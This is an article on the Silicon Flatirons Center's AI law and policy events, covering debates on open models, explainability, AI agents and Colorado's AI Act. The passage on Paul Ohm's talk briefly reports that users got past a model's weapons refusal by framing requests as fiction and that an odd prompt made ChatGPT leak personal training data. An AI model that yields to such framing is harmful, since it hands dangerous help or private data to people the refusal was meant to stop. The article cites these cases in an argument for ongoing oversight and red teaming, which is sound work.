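# Silicon Flatirons Center: Conferences, Debates and Publications on Artificial Intelligence Policy

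## The Center, its AI program and the public record of its events

Silicon Flatirons is a technology law and policy center at the University of Colorado Law School in Boulder. Phil Weiser, who later became Colorado's attorney general, founded it in 1999 to hold conferences on technology policy, which at the time mostly meant telecommunications. Since 2019 the Center has also held conferences, debates and lectures on how governments should regulate artificial intelligence, who should be held responsible when it goes wrong, and how it affects lawyers' work.

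The first conference, on telecommunications law for the twenty-first century, was about how policymakers should respond to the internet. It grew into an annual meeting called the Digital Broadband Migration. According to Silicon Flatirons' *History of the Annual Flagship Conference*, Vinton Cerf, one of the internet's designers, called it "the Davos of telecom", and the law professor Tim Wu coined the term "network neutrality" there. For 17 years the *Colorado Technology Law Journal* published much of the meeting's output, including speakers' full papers. The conference series ended in 2017, and a broader annual technology policy conference replaced it. The Center calls this conference its flagship and now holds it each February. AI has become a larger part of it. The 2024 flagship covered generative AI as one of several subjects on which countries were diverging, and the 2025 flagship covered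 the states' growing role in technology policy, including AI.

### Who runs it

Weiser led the Center for 19 years and left when he won the 2018 election for attorney general, according to BizWest's *Silicon Flatirons to search for new director as Weiser becomes AG*. Amie Stepanovich later held the post. When she resigned for a job in Washington, the Center named Brad Bernthal, a law professor who specializes in startups and early-stage finance, interim executive director, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Brad Bernthal Announced as New Interim Executive Director*. Bernthal and Harry Surden, another law professor, then split the 2022–23 academic year as interim directors. Bernthal became executive director on June 1, 2023, according to BizWest's *Bernthal named executive director of Silicon Flatirons* (2023).

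Matt Schmit succeeded Bernthal on November 1, 2025. Schmit is a former Minnesota state senator who championed that state's broadband office and later launched the one in Illinois, according to University of Colorado Law School's *Matt Schmit Joins Silicon Flatirons as New Executive Director* (2025). His broadband work is close to the Center's original focus.

Surden, a former software engineer, directs the Artificial Intelligence Initiative, one of six subject programs at the Center. Silicon Flatirons' *Artificial Intelligence Initiative* states that the program aims to improve discussion of AI policy through conferences, roundtables and reports. Silicon Flatirons' *Our Team* lists Margot Kaminski, a law professor who appears on the programs of several AI events, as director of the Privacy Initiative. Surden gave the keynote at both the 2025 and the 2026 AI conferences and co-wrote the reports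 on two earlier AI events, so he contributed to much of the written record.

### How the events work and who pays for them

Opening the March 2025 conference on AI agents, software that plans and carries out tasks with little human intervention, Surden said that in a typical academic setting "it's a bunch of professors talking to other professors". The Center instead tries to put people from government, companies, nonprofits and universities on the same stage. Surden called students its most important focus, and they help to run the day. In the event's transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Systems, and Law Conference* (2025), he also tied the Center's motto, "know what's next", to a promise to be humble about extrapolating from current trends. Such panels are good for finding out where interested parties differ but less good for finding out who is right, since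 a company's lawyer can be expected to argue for the company.

The AI conferences usually run for a day, with a keynote and then panels. Some events are Oxford-style debates, in which two sides argue for and against a motion; a 2024 debate was about whether AI models should be open. The center also holds single lectures, private roundtables and a series on ethics. Practitioners come partly because many sessions carry the continuing legal education credit that lawyers need to keep their licenses. Silicon Flatirons' *Impact Report 2022* lists 19 events, 196 guest speakers and more than 2,500 attendees between July 2022 and June 2023, with 29 general credits and 5.6 ethics credits available. Those totals include startup evenings and radio spectrum meetings. Six of the events listed were about AI.

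The Center's money comes from donors. Surden thanked individuals, law firms, businesses and nonprofits in 2025, and the Center had 40 supporters in 2022–23. Silicon Flatirons (2023) offered nine levels of annual support, from $500 to $100,000, with benefits such as a logo at public events, free registrations and, for larger donors, invitations to roundtables or other non-public events. Silicon Flatirons' *Our Supporters* lists Nancy Pierce at the "Summit" level, which was $50,000 on the 2023 schedule, and several individuals at the lowest levels.

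In a statement on independence on the same page, the Center describes itself as "fully funded" by its supporters and adds that "our programming and initiatives remain staunchly unbiased and objective". The statement includes no procedure for handling a donor's interest in a topic or a panel. Nothing in the record shows a donor shaping an AI event. Still, AI rules affect law firms and businesses, and readers may want to know who employs a speaker and whether that employer donates to the Center.

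The Center presents the ethics sessions jointly with the Daniels Fund Ethics Initiative Collegiate Program at Colorado Law. The Daniels Fund is a Denver charitable foundation.

### The events

Most of the dates and titles below come from Silicon Flatirons' *Archive* of past events. The flagship conferences run for two days, and the table lists the first day.

| Date | Title or subject | Form and record |
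|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Explainable AI | Conference |
| Nov 9, 2021 | The State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence in the Practice of Law | Online conference; report |
| Sep 27, 2022 | AI and law firms' own data | Roundtable; report |
| Oct 20, 2022 | Ethical debt and AI | Ethics lecture; slides |
| Nov 10, 2022 | Artificial Intelligence and Law (Austin W. Scott, Jr. Lecture) | Lecture; program |
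| Nov 16, 2022 | The Law of AI Ethics | Ethics lecture; program |
| Feb 27, 2023 | Building AI Responsibly | Ethics lecture; program |
| Mar 20, 2023 | The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development | Ethics lecture; program, related article |
| Apr 20, 2023 | Generative AI | Roundtable; report without names |
| Apr 21, 2023 | Exploring Generative AI and Law | Conference; program, livestream |
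| Sep 26, 2023 | Generative Artificial Intelligence and Access to Justice | Ethics series; program, livestream |
| Oct 6, 2023 | Generative AI and Copyright | Program, livestream |
| Oct 24, 2023 | ChatGPT Should be Admitted to Practice Law in Colorado | Program |
| Feb 4, 2024 | Global Fractures in Technology Policy | Flagship; program, livestream |
| Mar 19, 2024 | Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development | Ethics lecture; slides |
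| Feb 2, 2025 | Examining the New Federalism in Technology Policy | Flagship; program, webinar |
| Mar 6, 2025 | Ethics of AI in healthcare | Ethics series; program, livestream |
| Mar 7, 2025 | Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Systems, and Law | Conference; transcript, video |
| Apr 1, 2025 | The Ethics of AI and Privacy | Ethics series; program, webinar |
| Nov 7, 2025 | AI and the Future of Copyright Politics | Program, livestream |
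| Nov 10, 2025 | The Future of Legal Work in the Age of Artificial Intelligence | Discussion; program, livestream |
| Feb 1, 2026 | 2026 Flagship Conference | Flagship; program, livestream |
| Mar 5, 2026 | Powering AI: data centers and energy demand | Lunch-hour session; program, livestream |
| Mar 6, 2026 | Using AI Well | Conference; transcript, video |

After March 2026, the Center's events focused on startups and entrepreneurship through mid-August. A policy conference on radio spectrum followed on November 9 and 10. The program in Silicon Flatirons' *Spectrum Policy Initiative Conference* lists a keynote by David Clark of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and planned discussions of when efficiency and automation make systems more resilient and when they create hidden dependencies. AI is at most a background topic at the conference. The next flagship conference is due in February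 2027.

### What the records can show

A program lists the people the Center invited and the questions it hoped they would discuss, but the event itself can differ. In March 2025, illness kept Kaminski away and led to other late cancellations. Surden, who was already giving the keynote, ended up moderating two of the three panels. A program therefore does not reliably show who said what at such an event.

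A transcript settles that question. The Center published the transcript of its March 2025 event four months later, and that of its March 2026 event, Silicon Flatirons' *Using AI Well* (2026), after ten days. Both have timestamps keyed to the videos, which help because the text has mistakes. For example, Surden's mention of Claude Code, a programming tool from the AI company Anthropic, appears as "Cloud Code". The recording is more reliable when an argument depends on a single word or figure.

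An outcomes report is a summary written after an event, with more detail than a program but less than a transcript. *The State of the Art of Artificial Intelligence* (Botan and Surden, 2024) covered the November 2021 conference two and a half years after it took place. It attributes some remarks by name and others to "a panelist". ChatGPT came out before the report appeared, which could have tempted Botan and Surden to revise old forecasts, but they kept Surden's 2021 view that AI would not match human abstract thinking within five years. In March 2026, Surden told his audience that he had not expected the leap in capability that came with ChatGPT. Keeping his earlier forecast makes the report a more trustworthy record of what informed people thought in 2021.

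Two more reports come from private roundtables. One of them, Decker's *Fall 2022 Technology and Legal Services Report*, summarizes a discussion among lawyers, investors, librarians and legal technology companies about using AI to search a law firm's past cases and deals. One suggestion was that mining market data would put the two sides of a transaction on a more equal footing, since each would know more of what the other knows.

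The other roundtable met on April 20, 2023, a day before the public conference on generative AI. *Generative AI Roundtable* (Botan and Surden, 2024) names none of the speakers because the participants had adopted the Chatham House rule, which lets people repeat what they heard but not identify who said it. The moderator began by asking for the case that large language models, the text-generating systems behind ChatGPT, were no big deal. One participant thought recent advances had perhaps taken the technology from 70 to 80 percent accuracy, while law and healthcare needed closer to 95 or 100. Another said full accuracy might be five years away, or maybe fifty. A third compared the public to someone who sees a dog stand on its hind legs and infers that it can dance.

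The moderator then asked how to respond if this was a big deal. One participant wanted to work from the bottom up, through existing privacy, insurance and malpractice law, because AI's risks vary so much with the setting. Another answered that this approach had already failed and that Congress had to act. This participant said experts had agreed early on that AI should be transparent and explainable, but OpenAI had gone its own way and its rivals were now chasing it. Others proposed audits, or ethics officers modeled on the privacy officers companies already have. One speaker suggested banning some public uses until the benefits and harms were clearer.

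The report is useful for the range of arguments circulating a few weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4, but it is weak evidence of what anyone believed. The accuracy figures are one person's impression and were not based on a test, and Botan and Surden acknowledge that some of the skeptics were playing devil's advocate. Larger donors can receive invitations to roundtables, and because the report does not name participants, readers cannot check whether any of those donors took part in this one.

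### The ethics sessions

The ethics series began with four lectures in the 2022–23 academic year. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado Boulder, gave the first. Programmers use the term technical debt for the later repairs that a quick fix makes necessary. Fiesler (2022), in *Innovating like an optimist, preparing like a pessimist*, defined ethical debt similarly, as the consequences of ignoring possible harms on the assumption that they can be fixed once they appear. One of her examples was a rule at NeurIPS, a large machine learning conference, that authors must describe the wider effects of their work. Some researchers said in a survey that they did not feel qualified to do so. As a remedy, Fiesler has students practice by inventing futures in the manner of the television series *Black Mirror*. Her slides quote an observation from that teaching that people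 picture a middle-class white user unless someone carefully prompts them to think more broadly. This is decent evidence that foresight is hard and that prompting matters, but the slides offer no data on whether trained students go on to build less harmful products.

Kaminski's lecture in November 2022 was about what lawmakers had proposed or enacted. According to the Silicon Flatirons program, Kaminski planned to discuss two approaches. Most recent American proposals would regulate risk, with duties that apply to a whole system before it does damage. The other approach is an individual right to contest an AI decision, modeled on due process, the principle that the state must give people a fair hearing before it takes something from them. A lender's system might pass an audit of its average performance and still refuse someone a loan because of an incorrect record, and only a right to contest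 would help that applicant.

In February 2023 Rumman Chowdhury, then of the Parity Responsible Innovation Fund, spoke on the harms of AI systems in everyday life, with Fiesler as commenter. The main example announced in Silicon Flatirons' *Building AI Responsibly* was software that advises judges on bail. A month later Alex Hanna of the Distributed AI Research Institute spoke about the data from which developers build such systems. Her talk is missing, but a 79-page article she wrote with Khan covers the subject, surely in more depth than an evening lecture could. In *The Subjects and Stages of AI Dataset Development*, Khan and Hanna (2022) argue that legal scholars have paid too little attention to datasets compared with computer and social scientists, and they propose a framework for holding dataset makers accountable. They wrote the article six months before Hanna came to Boulder, so it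 cannot show how the audience responded to the idea.

In March 2024, Anthony Aguirre lectured on AI systems that did not exist yet. Aguirre teaches at the University of California, Santa Cruz, and works with the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the dangers of powerful technologies. The slides in *Ethical Horizons in Advanced AI Development* (Aguirre, 2024) open with a history in which AI "does not really work" until about 2015 and narrow AI, the kind built for one task, is solved by about 2021. According to the University of Colorado Boulder's announcement, the talk would then cover general-purpose systems, followed by superhuman AI. Earlier lecturers had mostly discussed discrimination, bail and data, areas in which people already had complaints.

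The Center started an ethics series in October 2024 under Melanie Kay, who directs the Daniels Fund program at the law school. The series has a wider scope that includes startups and business transactions, according to Silicon Flatirons' *Emerging Technology Ethics with Nick Bilton*. A session on AI in healthcare followed on March 6, 2025, the day before the conference on agents.

The last event of that academic year, on April 1, was about AI and privacy. Vivek Krishnamurthy of the law school moderated, and the program lists five panelists: Stevie DeGroff of the Colorado attorney general's office, Shelby Dolen of the law firm Husch Blackwell, Kathleen McInerney of the consultancy IG Strategies, Calli Schroeder of the advocacy group Electronic Privacy Information Center, and Kaminski. They were to compare the European Union's approach with the state-by-state approach in the United States and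 to cover Colorado's efforts. The panel was closer than the earlier ethics lectures to the mix of speakers Surden had described a few weeks before.

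## Whether AI systems can be held to account: explanation, openness and oversight

In 2019 the Center's speakers mostly asked how a person could find out why a computer had advised against hiring them or granting them bail. By 2024 they were arguing about the large general-purpose models behind products such as ChatGPT, and whether outsiders should be able to inspect and rebuild them. A year later software had begun to act on users' behalf, and speakers asked who would be responsible for the results.

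### Explanations and the right to object

Surden and Kaminski organized the Center's conference on explainable AI on May 3, 2019. In *Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, a University of Colorado Law School interview from before the conference, Kaminski defined explainable AI as AI that explains how or why it reaches a decision. She said that lawyers and computer scientists mean different things by "explanation". A lawyer may want to know whether a decision was legal or justified, or how to challenge it.

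Silicon Flatirons' program *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* listed four panels. The first, with Mireille Hildebrandt of the Vrije Universiteit Brussel and Pauline Kim of Washington University in St. Louis, was to ask what problem explanations were supposed to solve. The second, with Joshua Kroll of Berkeley and the law professor Kiel Brennan-Marquez, compared computer scientists' and lawyers' ideas of explanation. The third, on different countries' laws, included Michael Veale of University College London and Andrew Selbst of the research institute Data & Society. The last, on the way forward, included Deirdre Mulligan of Berkeley and Brent Mittelstadt of Oxford. Only one of the 19 panelists, Michael Philips of Microsoft, came from a company.

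Kaminski favored combining system-wide rules that apply before any harm occurs with "some form of individual transparency or even contestability". Senators Ron Wyden and Cory Booker had just proposed a bill that would make companies assess their algorithms and reduce the risk of bias. Kaminski said the bill would be enough if bias were the only concern and if agencies enforced the law strongly enough that individuals didn't need to bring their own challenges. But some people also value explanations because they let a person push back and keep some dignity and autonomy. People also tend to trust a machine's decision more than another person's, and often can't judge whether that trust is justified.

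Surden was less sure that explanations would help. He said that many of AI systems' explanations at the time were dry technical accounts of data and algorithms, not the kind of justification people expect from a judge or an employer. He did not know whether useful explanations were technically achievable. Even if they were, he said, the lack of explanation might be a minor problem compared with the larger social issues around AI.

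These doubts are a weaker objection to a right to contest than to explainability. A person who is refused a loan because of an incorrect record can get the record corrected without understanding the model. The doubts matter more when every fact is accurate and the applicant objects to how the model weighed them.

According to COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt presentation at Silicon Flatirons in Boulder, Colorado*, Hildebrandt's talk was about whether systems such as real-time bidding, the automated auction of advertising space, are an effective way to sell things or a hoax built on opacity and p-hacking. P-hacking means trying one analysis after another until something looks statistically significant. If these systems are a hoax, an explanation of why someone saw a particular advertisement would be of little use.

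### Whether the law should force models open

On February 4, 2024, four speakers at the flagship conference debated whether the law should require the most powerful generative AI models to be open. Andy Hartman, a Colorado district judge, presided. In the transcript, Silicon Flatirons' *2024 Flagship Conference* (2024), Hartman defined an open model as one that gives the public enough "to build new models without permission of the owner". Under his definition, others should also be able to reproduce the work and see how the developer did it, though they could use the underlying data only as the law permitted. In the first vote, 47.5 percent supported the motion and 52.5 percent opposed it.

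Luis Villa, co-founder and general counsel of the software company Tidelift, argued that society can't regulate a black box that a few chief executives control. He said open-source software was still subject to the law, since projects such as Linux had complied with export controls for decades and some open-source developers had gone to jail. Capable open models already existed in France, the United Arab Emirates and elsewhere, he argued, so governments would have to learn to police them whatever they did about commercial ones. Villa also thought openness was the best source of competition. He contrasted search, where he put Google's share at 92 percent, with web hosting, where the biggest companies had 40 percent.

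Fiesler, on the same side, wanted outside researchers to be able to look for bias, privacy problems and security flaws. Companies rarely publish audits that make them look bad. She recalled one exception, a study in which Twitter's own ethics team found bias in the software that cropped users' pictures, and said that the team no longer existed.

Paul Ohm, a Georgetown law professor and former programmer, disagreed with them. He argued that generative AI would greatly increase fraud, harassment and misinformation, and that compulsory openness would make this very difficult problem essentially impossible to solve. Blake Reid, a law professor at Colorado, said regulators had at least a marginal hope of controlling a handful of companies, but the number of targets would grow by orders of magnitude if anyone could download the models. Reid also suspected that large companies praised openness to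 surround themselves with sympathetic small businesses and researchers and so avoid regulation.

The most useful exchange began when Ohm asked how anyone would keep an open model from fraudsters while giving it to honest researchers. Villa replied that society would have to sort this out afterward, as it had with the printing press, since the alternative was censorship in advance. Fiesler asked what a bad actor could do with an open model that was impossible with a closed one. She said the fake sexual images of Taylor Swift then in the news had come from a Microsoft tool, although Ohm had said nobody knew which tool it was. Ohm conceded that companies often run closed systems badly. But the owner of a closed model can still change its filters or retrain it, which nobody can do to copies on thousands of private laptops. This argument is stronger than his claim that openness would multiply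 the harms, for which he offered no figures.

Someone then asked Villa and Fiesler why they loved Mark Zuckerberg so much, since his company, Meta, was the loudest advocate of open release. (The transcript attributes the question to Hartman, but it sounds like Ohm.) Villa answered that he could download Meta's Llama model but could not find out what data Meta had used to train it. Llama therefore did not meet the debate's definition of open, but a fraudster could still run it at home. Such a release carries the risk that worried Ohm and gives Fiesler's researchers only part of what they need.

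The audience voted again at the end, but the transcript notes only applause and gives no figures. Ohm told the audience "You're all dead to me now" and later complained of "seven or eight of you who switched sides", so the motion probably gained support. Before the closing speeches, Hartman had warned that the speakers were using hyperbole and "don't necessarily believe what they've said". Ohm's own view seems to have been more mixed, since he said that afternoon that open source would bring both more people looking for the bad things in models and more people doing bad things with them.

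The White House had asked the National Telecommunications and Information Administration, which advises the president on telecommunications and information policy, for a report on a narrower subject, models with widely available weights. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training. People who have them can run and adapt the model, but they can't retrace how the developer made it. Alan Davidson, who headed the agency, told the conference he was glad of the assignment because anxiety about language models could easily have led to "a quick rush to judgment". The agency would consider safety and security, and also the danger that a few companies would control the most important systems.

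Villa was right that capable open models were coming anyway. According to Silicon Flatirons, Surden estimated in March 2025 that the best freely available models were about six months behind the best closed ones, down from two years in late 2022, and said the gap was still closing. But he called such models "not quite open source", and a model can catch up in ability while its training data stays secret.

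### Ohm's case for continuous oversight

Ohm spoke again on the afternoon panel, "Regulation and Artificial Intelligence", this time about his own research on foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which developers build many applications. He was writing a paper on the subject for a Columbia law and technology journal. In the talk, he made four claims and drew a lesson for regulators from each.

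Ohm's first point was that generative AI models would bring massive benefits and extraordinary harms. He expected them to replace many of the smaller systems that companies used to screen résumés or make other decisions, perhaps within two or three years. People who cared only about older kinds of automated decisions would then have to care about generative AI too. He also expected the models to become platforms, and thought regulators should consider what they had got wrong with earlier ones.

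Nobody can know for certain what risks remain inside a foundation model. Researchers had recently found that an odd but harmless-looking request made ChatGPT print pieces of its training data, including someone's phone number and email address, and they could not explain why. Ohm compared this research to zoology, since the scientists were probing a new species to see what it did. He expected a steady stream of such discoveries and concluded that companies' own incentives would never be enough. Government auditors and red teams, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, would have to look too.

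The third claim was that when a company finds that its model does something harmful, it can only add a fix that will probably work, and determined people will try to get around it. OpenAI had trained its models to refuse requests for help with weapons, for example, but users had defeated the safeguard by presenting the request as fiction. Ohm described himself as a lover of "command and control" regulation, but this persuaded him that licensing a language model before its release was "pretty futile", because it is too hard to tell at that point whether the developer has found and dealt with the risks. He preferred the approach of the agencies for consumer products and highway safety, which keep working with manufacturers to find and reduce new dangers.

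Finally, Ohm distinguished four ways to get a model to do what someone wants:

- **Pre-training** gives the model its general grasp of language from a very large body of data.
- **Fine-tuning** adapts its behavior with further, narrower training.
- **Reinforcement learning** rewards the outputs that people or other systems prefer.
- **In-context learning** relies on instructions or examples in the request itself and leaves the model unchanged.

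He thought governments would usually do better to control fine-tuning than pre-training, because they would be more likely to prevent harm and would leave more of the model's useful abilities intact.

The plan works better for closed models than for open ones. A regulator can ask a company to fine-tune its model again when a new problem appears, but anyone who has downloaded an open model's weights can keep the old version or fine-tune it in the opposite direction. Ohm's position in the morning debate, however exaggerated, fits his research on this point.

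### What the other panelists made of it

Bhavna Thakur, chief operating officer of the financial technology company TIFIN.AI India, disagreed with Ohm about training data. Thakur compared pre-training to the subconscious mind and fine-tuning to the conscious mind, and asked how anyone could correct a model without knowing what had gone into it. Ohm replied that this was an empirical question, and that some studies had found fine-tuning could remove bias at about a hundredth of the cost, even when nobody knew where the bias came from. Scott Deutchman of Google added that a model may need to see some harmful material to learn what not to generate. Neither response fully answers Thakur's objection, because a regulator who can't see the data has to guess which biases to test for.

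Beverley Hatcher-Mbu of Development Gateway, a nonprofit that builds open-source technology and advises governments, also wanted regulation to focus on data, including who shares it and how they protect it. Hatcher-Mbu was mystified that people wanted to invent new legal frameworks when human rights law went back to 1948 and AI mostly repeated harms people already inflicted on one another.

Deutchman supported regulation in proportion to risk and gave the energy grid as an example of a high-risk use. He said Google's existing measures included tests by thousands of people around the world and invisible watermarks in AI-generated images. Ohm thought companies did "a laughably bad job" when left to themselves. Google had cleaned a training dataset by deleting every document that contained a term from a list of obscenities, which included "gay sex". Anthropic had given its Claude model written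 principles, some from the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and some from Apple's terms of service. These examples show engineers making odd choices about values, though they don't show that a government would choose better.

In his session later that day, Davidson compared what was missing to financial auditing. Investors can trust a company's accounts because there are standards, firms that check the books, and enough disclosure for those firms to do so. He thought it would take years to build the same arrangements for AI.

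Cameron Kerry of the Brookings Institution wanted countries to cooperate through "a network of networks", in which governments and standards organizations work in parallel and keep adjusting. He preferred this to the world body, similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency, that others were calling for. Kerry had led the Obama administration's work on a consumer privacy bill of rights and had seen how badly the United States and Europe could clash over data protection. To avoid a repeat, he helped to run a forum that had brought officials from seven governments together with outside experts for about 20 roundtables over four years. When he spoke, the European Union had just agreed on final terms for its AI Act, which sorts uses of AI by risk and bans some of them, and the Group of Seven large economies had adopted a code of conduct that began as a project between Washington and Brussels.

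Ohm said he preferred different rules in every country, and maybe in every state, to suit local conditions. Kerry agreed only in part. He said some rules needed to cross borders, because China could train models in its own language but speakers of many smaller languages would have to adapt someone else's models. He thought governments should regulate applications and outcomes. Surden, who moderated, supported Ohm's preference for repeated correction. He had looked back at what policymakers feared from social media between 2006 and 2008, and found little about addiction, teenagers' mental health or polarization.

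At the next day's panel on deepfakes, Danielle Citron, a law professor at the University of Virginia, said that about 90 percent of the deepfakes researchers counted online in 2019 were sexual and that nearly all of those used women's faces. Citron wanted the law to apply to the sites that profit from them, while Matt Perault of the University of North Carolina worried that changing Section 230, the federal law that shields platforms from liability for what users post, would cause other problems.

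### Agents and the law already on the books

At the Center's conference on autonomous systems on March 7, 2025, Surden's keynote showed that AI systems could now carry out tasks. He showed OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, registering him for the conference. It found the page and the form without help, then stopped to ask whether he would attend in person. A year earlier, such agents often got stuck or typed a name into the postal code box. Surden thought AI had been improving by about 10 percent a year, though he admitted he had made up the figure. These small gains had added up until an agent could get 10 to 40 steps right in a row.

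Nathan Schneider, who teaches media studies at the University of Colorado Boulder, objected to calling AI agents "autonomous" because they still depended on the companies that controlled and adjusted them, on investors and on other people's data. Many people could therefore be held responsible. Elana Zeide of the University of Nebraska doubted the usual remedy of having a person review each decision, because reviewers tend to defer to the machine and, after enough repetitions, approve its decisions the way everyone accepts terms of service. Lucas Thelosen's company, Gravity Foundation, sold a data analyst made up of 32 AIs, one of which checked the others' work. Thelosen included this check because his contracts made him responsible for accuracy. This is limited evidence that contract law can make a developer careful, at least when the customer is a business with a contract to enforce.

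On the next panel, Paul Lin, chief executive of Returned.com, played a recording in which an AI copy of his voice phoned the retailer J.Crew and asked for a return label, which the employee agreed to provide. Lin did not know what law covered this, and said a congressman who heard the recording had been speechless. He doubted that regulation could keep up, since people would find workarounds as they had with music downloads. Surden saw software that could mimic a person's voice and hold a conversation on their behalf as a sign that something new had happened.

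Schroeder saw the harms of AI as old ones on a larger scale. Consumer protection, contract and antitrust law already applied to AI, but each covered only part of the problem, and large companies could exhaust an agency by arguing over whether a rule applied to them. Schroeder wanted governments to enforce existing law first and then look for gaps. Schroeder also thought AI developers should eventually have to curate their data and test their systems for unequal results, much as seat belts became mandatory years after cars came into use.

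David Levine, a law professor at Elon University, thought the J.Crew employee should perhaps have known that the caller was a bot, but he wasn't convinced that this required a new law. He was more bothered by trade secrecy, which keeps outsiders from examining code and training data. Even access might not be enough, because the people who build AI models often can't say why one produced a given output. Levine contrasted this with a voting machine, where an expert who has the code can say how it will count a vote. Surden had the same worry in 2019, and the problem limits how much the openness Villa and Fiesler wanted could achieve.

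The panel also disagreed about Europe's AI Act. Surden said its drafters wrote most of it before ChatGPT, when a system usually had one purpose and they could predict its risks, whereas a general-purpose model might do anything its user asks. Levine defended the law as a signal to developers that someone was watching, even if it fitted the technology badly. Schroeder thought it was out of date in places but liked its outright bans on some uses, which few other laws had tried.

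A separate panel dealt with self-driving cars. Silicon Flatirons' program, *Artificial Intelligence, Autonomous Systems, and Law*, listed the engineers Brian Argrow and Chuck Thorpe and the Maryland public defender Marc Canellas to discuss safety standards and liability for accidents. That morning, an audience member had asked who would be liable if a driverless Waymo taxi hit a pedestrian. Surden said society would have to choose, perhaps between the company and the passenger. He added that it should consider how often human drivers crash, so that the rules did not hold back a technology that might reduce accidents.

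## State rules, federal rules and innovation

The Colorado AI Act, passed in May 2024, tried to settle some of these questions in advance. It aimed to prevent discrimination by "high-risk" systems, roughly those that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Byte Back (2026), a blog on data law, describes it as the country's first comprehensive state AI law. Within two years, and before any company had to comply, the legislature postponed it, a court blocked it and a narrower law replaced it. Several people on the Center's programs worked on the law or its revision, and they disagreed about how much one state should do on its own.

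### The Colorado AI Act and its replacement

The 2024 act required developers, who design AI systems, and deployers, who use them, to take reasonable care. Developers also had to give deployers documentation. Deployers had to run a risk management program, assess each system's impact, explain certain decisions to the people affected and let them appeal. Deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from some of these duties.

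Kaminski and Krishnamurthy sat on the 26-member state task force that considered changes to the law, and Kaminski presented to it on how lawyers and engineers define AI. The Colorado Artificial Intelligence Impact Task Force's *Report and Recommendations* (2025), issued after five months of meetings, found apparent consensus on only a handful of minor changes. Industry and public interest groups firmly disagreed about whether to keep the duty of care, whether small businesses should be exempt, how appeals should work, and whether companies should get a chance to fix a violation before the attorney general acted. Many of the disputes were connected. For example, some groups' position on what companies must report to the attorney general could depend on what companies had to tell consumers.

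The act was due to take effect on February 1, 2026, but the legislature moved the date to June 30. In March, a working group backed by Governor Jared Polis proposed a replacement (Mondaq, *The Colorado AI Policy Work Group Proposes an Updated Framework*, 2026). Elon Musk's company xAI challenged the act, and on April 27 a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*, 2026). The replacement bill, SB 26-189, reached the Senate four days later. It passed the Senate 34 to 1 and the House 57 to 6, and Polis signed it on May 14. Senator Robert Rodriguez, who sponsored both laws, told CBS News (2026) that the first "was pretty aggressive".

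The new law relies mainly on notice, documentation and rights for people who get a bad result. It covers automated tools that "materially influence" decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. The summary in the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026) sets out these duties:

- **Developers** must tell deployers what the tool is for, what categories of data trained it, what its known limitations are and how people should use and review it.
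- **Deployers** must give notice when someone deals with such a tool. If the decision goes against that person, they have 30 days to explain the tool's role in plain language.
- **Both** must keep records for at least three years.

A person who receives an unfavorable decision can ask for the personal data the tool used, correct factual errors, and request a meaningful human review. This is close to the right to contest that Kaminski discussed in her 2022 lecture. The right to correct doesn't extend to opinions, predictions or scores, as Zweifel-Keegan (2026) notes in *A view from DC*. An applicant who accepts the facts in the file but thinks the software weighed them badly has to rely on the human review.

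The attorney general enforces the law and, until 2030, must give a company 60 days to fix a violation if a fix is possible. People can't sue under the new law, but it sets out how to divide the fault between developer and deployer if they sue for discrimination under older laws. Zweifel-Keegan reports that the new law applies to organizations of any size, including nonprofits, so in this respect it covers more than the law it replaced.

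According to the Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, these duties start on January 1, 2027, and the attorney general must adopt rules explaining parts of the law by the same date. The office published draft rules in August 2026 and scheduled a hearing for October 26. In May the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit could delay the start.

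### Weiser's case for a narrow law

The attorney general writing those rules is Weiser, the Center's founder. He set out his doubts about the original act on September 17, 2024, at a conference on state privacy law that Silicon Flatirons held with the State Center, which trains government attorneys, and Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy. In his speech, *Developing a True North for Regulating AI*, Weiser (2024) said that Colorado should protect consumers, welcome entrepreneurs and encourage innovation, and that these goals were compatible. The *Colorado Technology Law Journal* published an edited version under the same title (Weiser, 2025).

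Weiser began with two approaches to a new technology. Under the precautionary principle, which he associated with the European Union, regulators should be cautious or even impose severe limits whenever the effects are uncertain. Under the harm principle, they should consider whether the harms exceed the benefits. Weiser preferred the second and gave the Obama administration's 2011 guidance on nanotechnology as a model. The administration told agencies to weigh harms against benefits on the best available evidence, and to set performance goals where possible, so that the rules could change as people learned more.

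The EU's AI Act sorts uses by risk, which is also what Weiser wanted, so the contrast with Europe is weaker than his description of the precautionary principle suggests. He described the principle at its "logical extreme", where any fear might stop a technology from being tested. The harm principle is also difficult to apply, because it requires evidence of harm. A person turned down for a job may not know that software played any part in the decision, and unless someone has to disclose this, there may be little evidence.

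Weiser called the choice between disclosure in advance and review after the fact "a critical question". American discrimination law mostly works after the fact. His example was Citigroup, which federal regulators had punished under existing credit law for denying credit to Armenian Americans. If such laws were enough, he said, the state should not add requirements. But he also recalled that in the 1990s Robert Pitofsky, who chaired the Federal Trade Commission, hoped to protect privacy by having internet companies publish their policies and holding them to what they promised. After several years Pitofsky decided that the country needed a broader privacy law, which Congress still hadn't passed when Weiser spoke.

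Weiser wanted any duties the law imposed to apply to uses of AI with material risks. He thought a medical diagnosis needed special oversight but advice on decorating a home did not. The safeguard for a diagnosis might be as simple as having the software make recommendations to a doctor, who would decide. In 2023 Colorado had led 23 states in recommending this kind of approach to the US Department of Commerce, along with testing, transparency and possibly outside audits. The states also argued that AI is less risky when it makes suggestions for people to act on. That is true only if the people exercise some judgment, and at the Center's 2025 conference Elana Zeide objected that reviewers often defer to the machine.

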